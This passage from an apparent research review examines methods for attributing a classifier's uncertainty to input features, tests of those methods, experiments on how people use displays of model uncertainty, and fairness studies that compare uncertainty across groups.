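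If an attribution identified a blood test as a source of uncertainty, a hospital would repeat the test. None of these experiments takes a new measurement. They replace the blood test result with a typical one, or blur the mouth in a photograph instead of taking a sharper picture of it. Removing a feature in this way can show that the classifier's uncertainty depends on the feature's value, but finding out whether better information would reduce the uncertainty requires a second measurement.

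### The choice of replacement

A classifier usually can't accept a record with missing values, so researchers have to replace whatever they remove. Perez and colleagues used blurring, and found that their results depended heavily on its strength. A strong blur produces images unlike anything in the training data, and it made every attribution method look worse. They therefore tuned the blur for each task, using the weakest setting at which the classifier was as uncertain as possible about fully blurred images. They describe the published figures as the best measured performance.

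The tuning is justified because, if a classifier is confident about a blank image, removing everything would eliminate the uncertainty and look like a perfect explanation. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) found in *Back to the Baseline* that a network trained on ImageNet confidently chose a class for most of the replacements they tried, even when the replacement filled the whole image.

One study used the same removal procedure to test explanations of predictions, not of uncertainty. It ranked more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs and repeated the ranking with different replacements for the removed parts, including zeros, average values, random noise and shuffled patches. The order of the methods changed so much that a researcher could favour a particular method just by choosing the replacement.

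They also proved that this happens with linear models, where the reason is easy to see. Setting a feature to zero changes the output by the feature's weight times its value. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes it by half the weight on average, whatever the value. Take one feature with a weight of 1 and a value of 10, and another with a weight of 3 and a value of 1:

| Feature | Change when set to zero | Average change when noise is added |
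|---|---|---|
| Weight 1, value 10 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Weight 3, value 1 | 3 | 1.5 |

The first feature matters more in one test and the second in the other. Both rankings are correct, because the tests measure different things. Methods that multiply the slope by the value, such as Gradient × Input, are therefore best for the first test, and methods that use the slope alone are best for the second.

Picard and colleagues wanted a replacement that removes the information while keeping the image realistic. No existing replacement did both, and those that removed more information produced less realistic images. Picard and colleagues propose a replacement designed for each network, which improves this trade-off but doesn't eliminate it.

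The conflict is worse for uncertainty than for predictions. Removing evidence for a class normally lowers the probability of that class, so the direction of the effect is predictable. Uncertainty is harder to predict because removing a feature can raise it by taking away information or lower it by taking away a confusing detail, and a removal test measures only the net effect. Whatever replaces the removed feature can also add uncertainty if it looks strange, so an attribution method may do badly even if it has found the right feature.

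Running the test in reverse doesn't solve the problem. Perez and colleagues also started from a blurred image and revealed the pixels that should reduce the entropy most first. On handwritten digits, every method scored between 0.95 and 1.00 in this version. LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the classifier's outputs for altered copies of the input, scored 0.993, but only 0.021 in the ordinary removal test. Picard and colleagues found that the rankings from reverse tests are more stable, but that 80% of the score comes from images very unlike the training data.

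### Eight metrics and two datasets

Schiller and colleagues ran several of these tests in one study. They calculated diagonal covariance scores with different underlying explanation tools and judged the results by eight metrics. The datasets were Wine Quality, a regression task with 11 features, and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained five networks for each task and explained 100 test cases per network.

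To estimate uncertainty, they used Monte Carlo dropout and a variant called dropconnect, which switches off individual connections instead of whole units. The Wine Quality results for three of the five tools, with dropout, were:

| Metric | What it measures | Integrated gradients | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity (lower is better) | How evenly the scores are spread | 1.704 | 2.378 | 2.356 |
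| Repeatability, cosine | Similarity of scores in a rerun | 0.979 | 0.964 | 0.947 |
| Repeatability, rank | Similarity of rankings in a rerun | 0.967 | 0.005 | 0.128 |
| Feature flipping (lower is better) | Uncertainty as features are removed | 1.119 | 1.219 | 1.209 |
| Input stability (lower is better) | Change in scores after a small change in the input | 25.9 | 4.5 | 510.4 |
| Rank improvement | Whether a corrupted feature moves up | 0.719 | −0.498 | −2.012 |
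| Conveyance similarity, cosine | Match with a theoretical approximation | 0.916 | 0.626 | 0.682 |
| Conveyance similarity, rank | The same, for rankings | 0.899 | 0.041 | 0.156 |

Schiller and colleagues tested repeatability by explaining the same wine again with a different random seed. The new SHAP ranking was almost unrelated to the old one, with a correlation of 0.005. For LIME, the correlation was 0.128. Yet the reruns were nearly identical by the cosine measure, which compares the directions of the two lists of scores.

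Both can be true because the features' scores were nearly even, as the complexity row shows. With 11 features, the maximum complexity is $\ln 11$, or 2.398, for perfectly even scores, and SHAP and LIME came close to it. The differences between features were so small that their order changed by chance. For example, if one run gives three features scores of 1.00, 1.02 and 0.98, and the next gives 0.98, 1.00 and 1.02, the cosine similarity is 0.9996 but the rank correlation is −0.5. A user who saw only the top feature would see a different one from one run to the next.

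The covariance method isn't valid with tools that rely on random sampling, such as SHAP and LIME. Schiller and colleagues included these two to test whether the metrics would detect the fault, so the results don't show how good SHAP or LIME is in general. Most of the metrics detected it, but feature flipping barely did, since SHAP's almost arbitrary rankings scored only about 9% worse than those from integrated gradients. Input stability gave SHAP the best score, probably because nearly equal attribution scores can't change much in proportion. Both metrics would therefore be poor grounds for trusting an attribution.

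The rank improvement metric is another planted-noise test. For Wine Quality, the researchers moved one feature at a time to four standard deviations above its average and compared its old and new ranks:

$$RRI = \frac{\text{old rank} - \text{new rank}}{\text{old rank}}$$

Integrated gradients and two similar tools scored about 0.72, so the corrupted feature usually moved well up the ranking. The scale penalizes a fall in rank more than it rewards a rise. Moving from fifth place to first scores 0.8, but moving from first to fifth scores −4. With 11 features, a random new ranking would average −0.65. SHAP's score of −0.50 is therefore close to chance, and LIME's −2.01 is considerably worse.

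On MNIST, Schiller and colleagues inverted the colours of small patches, and the average was negative for every method, from −0.14 to −0.44. By this measure, corrupted patches moved down the ranking when they should have moved up. A negative average doesn't prove that most patches fell, because the scale is lopsided and a few large drops from the top can outweigh many rises. The kind of corruption may also matter, because if black has the value zero, inverting part of a white stroke automatically makes its Gradient × Input score zero. Schiller and colleagues leave open whether the attributions or the metric caused the result, so the experiment doesn't show that the attributions were wrong, but it also provides no evidence that they could locate corruption in an image.

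Conveyance similarity and rank improvement are both meant to measure whether uncertainty that enters at a known place reaches the right feature scores. Conveyance similarity compares the scores with a formula for how the explanations should vary when units are switched off at random. The two metrics were almost uncorrelated, with correlations between −0.11 and 0.09 on Wine Quality, depending on the method, and close to zero on MNIST.

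Schiller and colleagues conclude that the metrics capture different aspects of the property. Only rank improvement involves a source in the data. Conveyance similarity compares the calculated covariances with an approximation of the same covariances, so a high value shows that the calculation behaved as the theory predicts, but it could be high even if the underlying explanation tool misrepresented the network.

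They also checked whether each metric ranks the methods consistently from one test case to the next. For feature flipping, the average correlation between the rankings was 0.85 on Wine Quality but 0.26 on MNIST. With dropout, the four methods had almost identical averages on MNIST, between 0.745 and 0.749. They suggest that digits are so easy to classify that the ensemble's members hardly disagree about them. If the uncertainty starts near zero, a tiny change can be proportionally large. A removal test may therefore give little information about which method is best for easy images, and the best method may also differ from image to image.

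Dropconnect did better than dropout on most metrics, but the researchers applied dropconnect only to the network's last layer and dropout to several layers, so they didn't compare the two under the same conditions. They present the study as an illustration of how to use the metrics, and it covers only one family of attribution methods.

### Attribution by reconstruction error

*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* tests two related methods, RUE and egRUE, on medical data. In RUE, a decoder rebuilds the patient's record from the short code that the classifier uses for its diagnosis, and the uncertainty is the sum of the decoder's errors over all features. The reasoning is that the decoder and the classifier learned from the same patients, so both should do badly on unfamiliar ones.

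A weakness of RUE is that the classifier has no reason to keep irrelevant details in the code. The decoder may then rebuild those details badly, and RUE will name them as sources of uncertainty. The second method, egRUE, therefore multiplies each error by a weight $\omega_j$, the feature's share of importance for the prediction:

$$\sigma_{RUE}=\sum_j |x_j-\hat{x}_j| \qquad\qquad \sigma_{egRUE}=\sum_j \omega_j\,|x_j-\hat{x}_j|$$

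Here $\hat{x}_j$ is the rebuilt value. Suppose the decoder's error is 0.6 for smoking and 0.9 for diet. RUE then attributes 60% of the uncertainty to diet. If smoking has 90% of the importance and diet 10%, the weighted errors are 0.54 and 0.09, so egRUE attributes 86% of the uncertainty to smoking.

The estimated amount of uncertainty helped distinguish wrong decisions from correct ones. On four medical datasets, the chance that a wrong decision had a higher egRUE score than a correct one was between 79% and 93%. On the two made up of patient questionnaires and genetic data, plain entropy was nearly as good, at 81% for both, compared with 84% and 81% for egRUE. A theorem in the paper also gives upper and lower limits on the prediction error that are proportional to the uncertainty, but its proof assumes that every layer of the network is linear and invertible, which is not true of most neural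 networks.

There is much less evidence about the sources. In one test, the researchers removed the features with the highest scores from a colorectal cancer dataset, retrained the classifier and measured how well it separated patients with cancer from those without. Retraining avoids strange replacement values because the new classifier learns from records that lack the same features. Performance was generally higher and steadier after removing the features with the highest egRUE scores than after removing those with the highest RUE scores. The researchers take this as a sign that egRUE's explanations are more accurate.

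But the test measures the quality of the predictions, not their uncertainty. A method that always named irrelevant features would do very well, because removing them wouldn't make the predictions worse. Correctly naming an informative but imprecise blood test would lower a method's score, because even imprecise results can improve the predictions.

A second test used microscope images of eight kinds of blood cell. The researchers removed between 10% and 90% of each image, starting with the pixels that had the highest scores, and measured the area under the accuracy curve. The version of the method in egRUE scored 0.148, and three versions with other importance weights scored 0.133 to 0.144. Over that range of removal, an area of 0.148 corresponds to an average accuracy of about 19%. The most common cell type makes up 19.5% of the original dataset, so always guessing it would do about as well.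 At such low accuracy, differences of a percentage point or so are weak evidence about the sources of uncertainty.

In the paper's main example, the classifier wrongly predicted lung cancer for a 71-year-old man who smoked, and egRUE attributed just over half of the uncertainty to smoking. An oncologist commented that a yes-or-no answer about smoking wasn't enough and that one would need to know how much he smoked. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the score shows only that smoking was important to the prediction and hard for the decoder to rebuild. To test it, the researchers would have to add the number of cigarettes to the records, retrain the classifier and see whether its uncertainty about such patients fell.

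## Experiments with people who are shown a model's uncertainty

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) uses "utility" to mean whether an explanation helps people achieve a goal, such as making more accurate decisions. An explanation can be plausible, faithful or both without having utility. An oncologist's comments, for example, can show whether an explanation makes sense, but not whether it would help with the next diagnosis. Researchers therefore have to test utility on people. Sun's thesis includes one such test, on how evidence and explanations help people check an AI system's verdicts on factual claims.

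### Trust, reliance and accuracy

These experiments measure three outcomes. The first is reported trust, which is how much people say they trust the system when they fill in a questionnaire. The second is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The third is the accuracy of the final decisions.

These outcomes can change independently. Suppose that a classifier is right about 80 of 100 patients and there are only two possible diagnoses, so a doctor who rejects a wrong answer arrives at the right one:

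| Doctor | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80 |
| B | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80 |
| C | 76 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 86 |

Doctors A and B are equally accurate, but A accepts every decision the classifier makes, while B catches most of its mistakes. Doctor A might well report the most trust. A display that made doctor B act like doctor A would raise trust and leave accuracy unchanged, but B would no longer catch the classifier's mistakes.

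### Showing only the amount

*Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) reports two preregistered online experiments. In the first, 445 people read short descriptions of individuals from one of three public datasets and chose between two classes, such as whether a student would pass or fail. Some had no help, some saw a model's prediction, and some saw the prediction with a picture of its uncertainty. Everyone judged 40 cases and found out after each one whether they were right. The model was right in 76% to 88% of cases, depending on the dataset.

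Seeing the model's prediction raised people's accuracy by about 1.15 standard deviations, and seeing its uncertainty as well added about 0.27 more. Both figures are calculated from the published test statistics and group sizes. The second gain was only just significant (p = 0.049). Response times were about the same, so the gain didn't come from taking longer. People's confidence also matched their accuracy most closely when they saw the uncertainty. The published results don't show separately how often people accepted right predictions and how often they accepted wrong ones.

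Only 7 of the 148 people who saw the model's uncertainty were more accurate than the model, compared with 2 of the 150 who saw only its prediction. The others would have done at least as well by copying every prediction.

The second experiment, with 600 people, compared four displays, which showed either a single probability or a distribution, drawn as either a needle on a scale or a set of dots. Accuracy was about the same with all four, although Marusich and colleagues had expected the distributions to help more, and the dots most of all.

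The quality of the estimates is harder to judge. The researchers produced them by running the model on 100 copies of each record, each with a little random noise added. They compared the results with the true labels and found that Brier scores above about 0.25 went with wrong predictions. With two classes this is almost guaranteed, because a wrong prediction gives the true class a probability below 50%, which makes the squared error greater than 0.25. The check doesn't show that predictions with a stated probability of 70% were right 70% of the time. The researchers warn that their method isn't meant for real use, where nobody knows the true labels in advance.

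### Withholding uncertain advice

A system can also act on its uncertainty by giving no advice. Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023), in *Know What Not To Know*, tested this with 108 people, who read phrases from shoppers' descriptions and decided whether each was about a laptop or a jacket. Ten of the phrases were ambiguous, such as one saying that quality mattered more than brand. The researchers scripted the system's suggestions. It was always right about the clear phrases, but its behaviour on the ambiguous ones differed between groups:

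| Behaviour on ambiguous phrases | People's accuracy on them | Rated trustworthiness (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct suggestion | 76% | 5.78 |
| No suggestion | 69% | 5.72 |
| Wrong suggestion | 42% | 5.88 |

Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by 27 percentage points (about 1.5 standard deviations) compared with no suggestion. Correct suggestions raised it by 7 points, but this gain was not statistically significant. If people responded to a mixture of right and wrong suggestions as these groups did, a system would have to be right on roughly 79% of ambiguous phrases for its suggestions to do more good than harm.

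The trust ratings didn't reflect any of this. They didn't differ significantly between groups, and the system that was wrong about every ambiguous phrase had the highest average. Many people were also unaware of its influence, as 56% of those who received the wrong suggestions said the suggestions had not affected their decisions. Abstaining didn't seem to reduce the system's credibility. A real system would be less precise than this one, and would sometimes withhold good advice or give bad advice.

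### Better and worse estimates of the same classifier

In *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) tested whether the quality of the estimate matters. Sixteen engineers and scientists, eight in each of two rounds, worked with an image classifier that was right 80% of the time. For each of 50 photographs, the system indicated whether it needed help, and the person had five seconds to decide whether to take over. The person saw the classifier's label and confidence only afterwards.

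Everyone worked with two versions. One used the probability of the predicted class as its confidence. The other used a separate neural network that had learned to predict whether the classifier's label was correct. The classifier was equally accurate in both. These are the first-round results, with the first two rows calculated from the published counts:

| Outcome | Separate network | Class probability |
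|---|---|---|
| Classifier's errors that people caught | 76% | 53% |
| Correct labels that people left alone | 90% | 77% |
| Accuracy of the team | 95% | 90% |
| Reported trust | 34% higher | |

People caught more errors and interfered less with correct labels, so their reliance on the system became more appropriate. Their trust also rose, with a very large effect size (Cohen's d = 1.93, where 0.8 counts as large). In the second round, the system also used each person's predicted trust to decide whether to ask for help. Trust was 52% higher with the separate network, and reliance and team accuracy again improved.

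All the participants worked at the researchers' laboratory and had experience with AI. The task also suited them unusually well, since almost anyone can tell a horse from a ship at a glance. The experiment compared a good estimate with a poor one, so it doesn't show how much better people do with a good estimate than with none.

### Can people predict when a model will be unsure?

An explanation of uncertainty should at least teach people what makes the model uncertain. Antorán and colleagues tested whether CLUE does this. CLUE takes a record the model is uncertain about and changes it until the model becomes confident. Participants saw a record the model was uncertain about beside one it was certain about, then predicted whether it would be certain about a third. Half of the 18 questions used the COMPAS data on reoffending, and half used data on law students' academic performance.

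The certain record came from one of four sources, with ten machine-learning graduate students in each group:

| Source of the certain record | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| CLUE | 82.2% |
| A real record that a person had matched to the uncertain one | 62.2% |
| A random real record | 61.7% |
| One step in the direction that reduced the uncertainty fastest | 52.8% |

There were two possible answers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. People who used the last method, a version of sensitivity analysis, did slightly worse than those who saw a random record. Antorán and colleagues conclude that such linear explanations mislead people about a nonlinear model.

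The lead of 20 percentage points is large, but the evidence for it is weaker than the reported p-values imply. A rank test comparing ten people with ten others cannot produce a p-value as small as the lowest one reported, $2.6\times10^{-9}$, so the test must have treated every answer as independent. Answers from the same person tend to be related, and Antorán and colleagues acknowledge that this may violate the test's assumptions.

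More importantly, the participants never judged a defendant or a student. Someone could learn that prior convictions increase the model's uncertainty and still not know whether its predictions about people with convictions are right. The result supports the claim that people can understand a source of uncertainty, which is necessary for checking a decision, but it doesn't show that they can check one.

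### Noisy measurements in a wine test

*Show or Suppress?* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2021) measured people's decisions. Participants recruited online acted as wine inspectors. A model estimated each wine's quality from five chemical readings, some of them imprecise, and the participant accepted or rejected the wine. The analysis covered 131 people, who each used two of five displays and judged 15 wines with each display.

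The baseline display showed the uncertainty of each reading, the uncertainty of the overall score and an ordinary feature attribution, which gave the number of points each reading added or subtracted. A second display, "Show", added the uncertainty in each reading's contribution. For example, people could see that an imprecise alcohol reading might have added anywhere from one to four points. A third, "Suppress", instead reduced the credit given to imprecise readings and moved some of that credit to the other readings. A fourth combined Show and Suppress, and a fifth had no attribution.

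| Outcome | Baseline | Show | Suppress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per wine | 15.3 s | 18.3 s | about the same as baseline |
| Correct decisions out of 15 | 12.6 | 12.0 | 13.9 |
| Trust (1 = slightly agree, 2 = agree) | 1.35 | about the same as baseline | 1.92 |

The groups in the first two columns both knew how uncertain the overall score was, but only the second could see how much of that uncertainty was attributed to each reading. Comparing them therefore indicates whether naming a source helps. The second group took about 20% longer, made no better decisions, and didn't report significantly more trust or confidence.

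Suppression appears to have worked better, but the study's design favoured it. Wang and colleagues chose wines that the model scored accurately, so anything that persuaded people to follow the model would also have made them more accurate. They didn't measure appropriate reliance, and they expect that suppression would lead to misplaced trust when the model is wrong. Suppression can also make an explanation less faithful. If the model relies heavily on an imprecise alcohol reading, an explanation that plays down alcohol misrepresents the model. Participants could switch to the original attribution for comparison, which reduces this problem.

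Interviews with 12 other people help explain why the extra detail didn't improve decisions. Several thought the system had become less certain when they saw the uncertainty of the separate contributions, although the total hadn't changed. Some subtracted the uncertainty to consider the worst case, and others added it to justify accepting a borderline wine. An uncertainty range can also let people keep the opinion they started with. One woman believed that a low level of vinegar taint should raise the score. The display gave it a contribution of −0.1, with an uncertainty of 1.0, and she took this to mean that she could add a point.

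In an exploratory analysis of the "Show" display, people who said they tolerated uncertainty well gave scores that differed from the model's by 2.1 points on average, compared with 3.6 points for those who said they tolerated it less well.

### A map of uncertain cases

People who choose a classifier, rather than use one, may want to know where it is uncertain across a whole dataset. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025) asked 196 people to imagine buying a system to recognise handwritten digits. One group of 96 saw only accuracy figures. The other 100 also saw a map with a point for every image, marked as certain or uncertain, and example images of each kind.

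The second group compared two classifiers with the same accuracy figures but different maps. They had less trust in the one with more uncertain images, by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.52). Newen and colleagues call this successful trust calibration, because they had trained the less trusted classifier without regularisation, which usually makes a network generalise worse. But if two classifiers are equally accurate, the one that reports more uncertainty may just be indicating its mistakes more accurately, and that would be a poor reason to trust it less.

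The maps didn't make people more satisfied with the explanation or more trusting than the accuracy figures did. A difference in mistrust had a p-value of 0.070, above the study's threshold of 0.05, though the paper describes it as significant. Of the 85 people who explained how they compared the classifiers, 36 looked at the number of uncertain images and 29 looked at whether the labels on the examples made sense. Only the second method checks whether the classifier is uncertain about the right cases. Nobody in the study made a decision with a classifier's help, so the study provides no evidence about reliance or accuracy.

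### Locating the doubt in a language model's answer

Experiments from 2026 address similar questions about language models, which write an answer instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. The uncertainty may concern the whole answer, one step in the argument or a single word. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) compared the three in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*.

They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, with answers from the language model GPT-4o-mini. Half the answers were wrong. People could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group of 48 saw no uncertainty. The others saw a single figure for the answer, a diagram with a figure for each reasoning step, or shading that marked uncertain words. The table gives the share of answers that people agreed with:

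| Uncertainty shown for | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 points |
| The whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 points |
| Each reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 points |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 points |

Shading the uncertain words raised agreement with correct answers by 5.9 points and with wrong ones by 5.6. People agreed with the model more often but were no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Because half the answers were wrong, the two effects cancelled out and accuracy didn't improve. The smaller difference for the whole-answer figure might suggest that showing this figure made people worse at spotting errors, but the result wasn't statistically reliable.

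The reasoning diagrams had a different effect. People who saw them opened a link for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group that saw no uncertainty, and searched the web for 25% instead of 34%. They were also less confident in their own answers, and no more accurate. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagrams let people judge an answer's reliability without outside sources. If so, people were relying on the model's description of its own uncertainty instead of an independent check.

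The three displays used different methods of estimating uncertainty as well as different graphics, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of detail. The researchers kept estimates that gave high confidence to wrong answers, because current language models often produce them. The results therefore apply to people using realistic but unreliable estimates.

### Warnings in the right place

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, used a puzzle to test how much difference a perfect warning would make. A person describes a piece, and a model that can process both images and text chooses one and reports what it did. The person can't see the result. The 210 participants read recorded exchanges and judged whether the model had picked the right piece.

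With the model's ordinary messages, people accepted 78% of wrong moves and couldn't tell them from correct ones. For another group, the researchers added a precise description of the chosen piece, and an expression of doubt when they knew the move was wrong. People then accepted only 36% of wrong moves but still accepted 74% of correct ones. But in real use, the wrong moves aren't known in advance. When the researchers instead placed the expressions of doubt according to the model's own uncertainty, which identified errors only slightly better than chance, people deferred to the warnings without making better decisions. Poelitz and colleagues conclude that such warnings can do more harm than good.

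Even when the warnings were correctly placed, people accepted more than a third of the mistaken moves. However, they were judging recordings, so they couldn't ask the model questions or correct it as they could in a real collaboration.

### Nurses and shift planners

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public or students. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) instead worked with 16 staff at a German hospital who would use such a system in their jobs. Twelve were ward managers or assistant managers who plan shifts, and four were nurses. The prototype forecast how many nurses a ward would need and how many would be absent, so it predicted quantities over time rather than classes.

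Every participant tried the forecasts with and without shaded uncertainty bands, then a third version that added a comparison of past forecasts with actual outcomes. An information button explained that a wider band meant a less certain forecast. The researchers drew the bands by hand to suit the tasks, so the study tests the display of uncertainty, not the quality of uncertainty estimates.

Participants were good at finding the days when the schedule needed changing, with an average score of at least 0.94 out of 1 in every version. They were much worse at finding the days with the most or least uncertain forecasts, where average scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.50. The bands lowered participants' confidence in their decisions from 5.00 to 3.94 on a seven-point scale. Confidence was 4.44 with the comparison with past forecasts, but this rise wasn't statistically significant.

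Many participants in this study misread the bands, and confidence had no significant relation to performance, so the drop in confidence may simply reflect confusion. Lower confidence would be welcome if people had been too sure of themselves.

In a separate part of the study, the system suggested six changes to a shift plan, with or without a short reason such as "reduction of overstaffing". People accepted an average of 4.50 suggestions with reasons and 4.44 without, and were about equally confident in both cases. Eye-tracking glasses showed that, when reasons were on the screen, people spent 24% of their viewing time on the suggestions, up from 19%, and 65% on the shift plan, down from 73%. A manager would need to look at the plan to check the suggestions, so the reasons may have replaced some of the checking, as the reasoning diagrams did for medical questions.

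### Why the results differ

The quality of the uncertainty estimate is the best-supported explanation, because Warmsley and colleagues and Poelitz and colleagues each varied it within a single experiment. Both found that people relied on a system more appropriately when its warnings matched its errors. If the estimate doesn't flag a mistake, displaying it can't help people find that mistake.

Whether people have information the model lacks is another explanation. Suppose a classifier is right about 57 of 60 easy patients and 24 of 40 hard ones, and its uncertainty estimates correctly identify the hard ones. Accepting every answer gives 81 correct diagnoses. If a doctor takes over the hard cases and is right about 75% of them, the total rises to 87. If the doctor is right about only 55%, it falls to 79, even though the uncertainty estimates are just as good. When there are two possible diagnoses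 and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a doctor with no extra information should accept an answer that is only 60% likely to be right, because the other diagnosis is 40% likely.

This helps explain the small gain that Marusich and colleagues found. Their participants had the same information as the model, so the uncertainty could do little more than discourage them from overruling good predictions. In the photograph task, people could see what the classifier had missed. Poelitz and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, by Zhang and colleagues, in which confidence scores made people more selective about the advice they accepted but didn't improve their decisions, because they struggled with the same cases as the model. A doctor who can examine the patient or order another test is in a better position than most of the people in these studies.

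How often the model's advice is correct also affects whether a display seems to work. For example, shading uncertain words raised agreement with correct and wrong answers by almost the same amount. If people had behaved in the same way, their accuracy would have risen by about 3.6 percentage points with 80% of the answers correct, and fallen by about 3.3 points with only 20% correct. The wine experiment used a model that was accurate throughout, and the medical experiment used one that was wrong half the time, so their accuracy results aren't comparable. Reporting the acceptance of right and wrong advice separately would solve this problem.

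Finally, people have to understand the display. In a pilot for the wine study, many members of the public couldn't read plots that showed the full distribution of uncertainty, so Wang and colleagues replaced them with plus-or-minus figures. Rollwagen and colleagues cite a skin-cancer screening study by Cao and colleagues in which people relied on a model more appropriately when they saw its uncertainty as a frequency, such as 7 cases in 10. The format made no difference in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, possibly because all four displays were easy enough to read.

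There appears to be no published trial in which people used explanations of a classifier's uncertainty in a deployed system. The closest example that Rollwagen and colleagues describe is a scheduling tool, introduced for 156 nurses at a hospital, that used Shapley values to explain its workload predictions. Scheduling became faster and produced fewer errors, and the nurses who engaged more with the explanations were more satisfied. But the tool didn't explain its uncertainty, and the benefits may have come from automating the schedule. The explanations may not have caused the higher satisfaction either, since nurses who already liked the tool may have been more willing to read them.

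## Fairness studies: what uncertainty shows about unequal treatment

A developer can average a classifier's uncertainty over thousands of decisions for each group to see whether it serves some groups worse than others, which is hard to see from one decision at a time. Bhatt and colleagues suggest collecting more data on a group when the classifier is highly uncertain about it. If a lender's classifier is uncertain because of one feature, such as a credit history that is patchy for recent immigrants, the lender also knows which feature to improve or replace. The lender can compare groups this way without knowing who repaid, which may take years to find out.

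Most fairness studies measure how uncertain a classifier is but don't attribute that uncertainty to features, so they test the first part of this argument much better than the second.

### Comparing average uncertainty

*Uncertainty as a Fairness Measure* (Kuzucu, Cheong and colleagues, 2023) divides one group's average uncertainty by the other's and calls the model unfair if the ratio is below 0.8 or above 1.2. The paper compares this ratio with standard fairness measures such as statistical parity, which requires a model to give each group a particular prediction equally often, and equalised odds, which requires each kind of error to be equally common in both groups.

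They trained a model on COMPAS, the data on reoffending by US defendants. A false positive here is someone who didn't reoffend although the model predicted it:

| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 68% |
| False positive rate | 34% | 10% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 66% |
| Aleatoric uncertainty | 0.230 | 0.158 |
| Epistemic uncertainty | 0.0006 | 0.0004 |

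Judged by accuracy alone, the classifier seems to treat defendants equally, but its error rates and uncertainty differ by race. Both kinds of uncertainty were about 50% higher for Black defendants, although they were the larger group in the data. Kuzucu and colleagues take this as a sign that a shortage of records isn't the cause. They suggest that biased labels may be responsible, but didn't test this with corrected labels.

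The false positive rates alone would have shown the unequal treatment, so the uncertainty is useful here mainly if it identifies the cause, which it may not. The aleatoric score appears to be $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of reoffending, and a calibrated model's error rate can't exceed the average of that score. If the model were calibrated, it would have been wrong about at most 23% of Black defendants and 16% of White defendants, but it was wrong about 30% and 32%. It was overconfident about both groups, and more so about White defendants, so at least some of the difference in uncertainty could come from a difference in calibration.

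One of their artificial datasets has a similar problem. The model was 95% accurate for both groups, but its aleatoric uncertainty was 4.7 times as high for one of them. In that group, the two classes lie on opposite sides of zero and never overlap, so there is no noise in the data, and the points are just close to the boundary between them.

Other researchers would define fairness using the two kinds of uncertainty. Ali, Lahoti and Gummadi (2021), in *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination*, argue that a fair model should equalise only the errors that come from epistemic uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (2023) similarly separates discrimination inherent in the data from discrimination that a better choice of model could remove. But if a blood test is less precise for one group, the resulting errors are aleatoric, so a standard limited to epistemic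 errors would not require a hospital to look for a better test. The standard would also depend on separating the two kinds of uncertainty, which current methods often do incorrectly.

### Calibration within each group

A classifier can also treat two groups unequally when its uncertainty is nearly equal for both. In another artificial dataset, Kuzucu and colleagues found total uncertainties of 0.335 and 0.323 for the two groups, a ratio of 1.04, but accuracies of 74% and 93%.

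An overall calibration test can miss the same problem. Suppose a classifier makes 100 decisions, all with a confidence of 80%:

| Group | Decisions | Correct | Accuracy | Stated confidence is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 80 | 68 | 85% | 5 points too low |
| Minority | 20 | 12 | 60% | 20 points too high |
| Everyone | 100 | 80 | 80% | right |

The overall calibration error is zero. Every decision has the same entropy, 0.500, so a rule that refers uncertain cases to a person would treat the two groups identically. But people who rely on the classifier's stated 80% confidence would be wrong about the minority twice as often as they expect.

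Testing calibration separately for each group reveals the problem, but it requires true outcomes, a record of who belongs to which group, and enough people in each group. Even if the classifier's long-run accuracy for the minority were 80%, it would get 12 or fewer of 20 decisions right about 3% of the time. A developer who tested dozens of small groups would probably find a gap this large by chance. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that researchers usually check fairness only for broad groups, which leaves differences between smaller subgroups unexamined.

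### Abstaining on uncertain cases

If a classifier makes more mistakes about one group, withholding its uncertain predictions might seem to make it fairer. Rosenblatt and Witter (2024), in *FairlyUncertain*, tested this as part of a benchmark with ten datasets. Five of the datasets involve classification, and the abstention results come from those. In one of them, the classifier predicts whether people have a high income:

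| Method | Error rate | Gap in statistical parity | Gap in equalised odds | People who got a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 22% | 0.18 | 0.17 | 100% |
| Abstain at random | 22% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 88% |
| Abstain when the predicted probability is uncertain | 18% | 0.19 | 0.15 | 83% |
| Adjust the decision thresholds for parity | 23% | 0.03 | 0.14 | 100% |

Abstaining on uncertain cases reduced errors but barely changed the imbalance in predictions. Adjusting the thresholds nearly eliminated that imbalance and lowered accuracy by one percentage point. Rosenblatt and Witter chose each abstention rate to give a good combination of accuracy and fairness, which gave abstention an advantage in the comparison. Across the classification datasets, abstaining changed statistical parity unpredictably, much as random abstention did.

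Abstention can even widen the gap between groups. Suppose a lender approves 60 of 100 applicants in one group and 40 of 100 in another, and each group includes ten borderline approvals and ten borderline rejections. If the classifier abstains on the borderline cases, the approval rates become 50 out of 80 and 30 out of 80. The gap grows from 20 percentage points to 25 because the groups differ most in the confident decisions.

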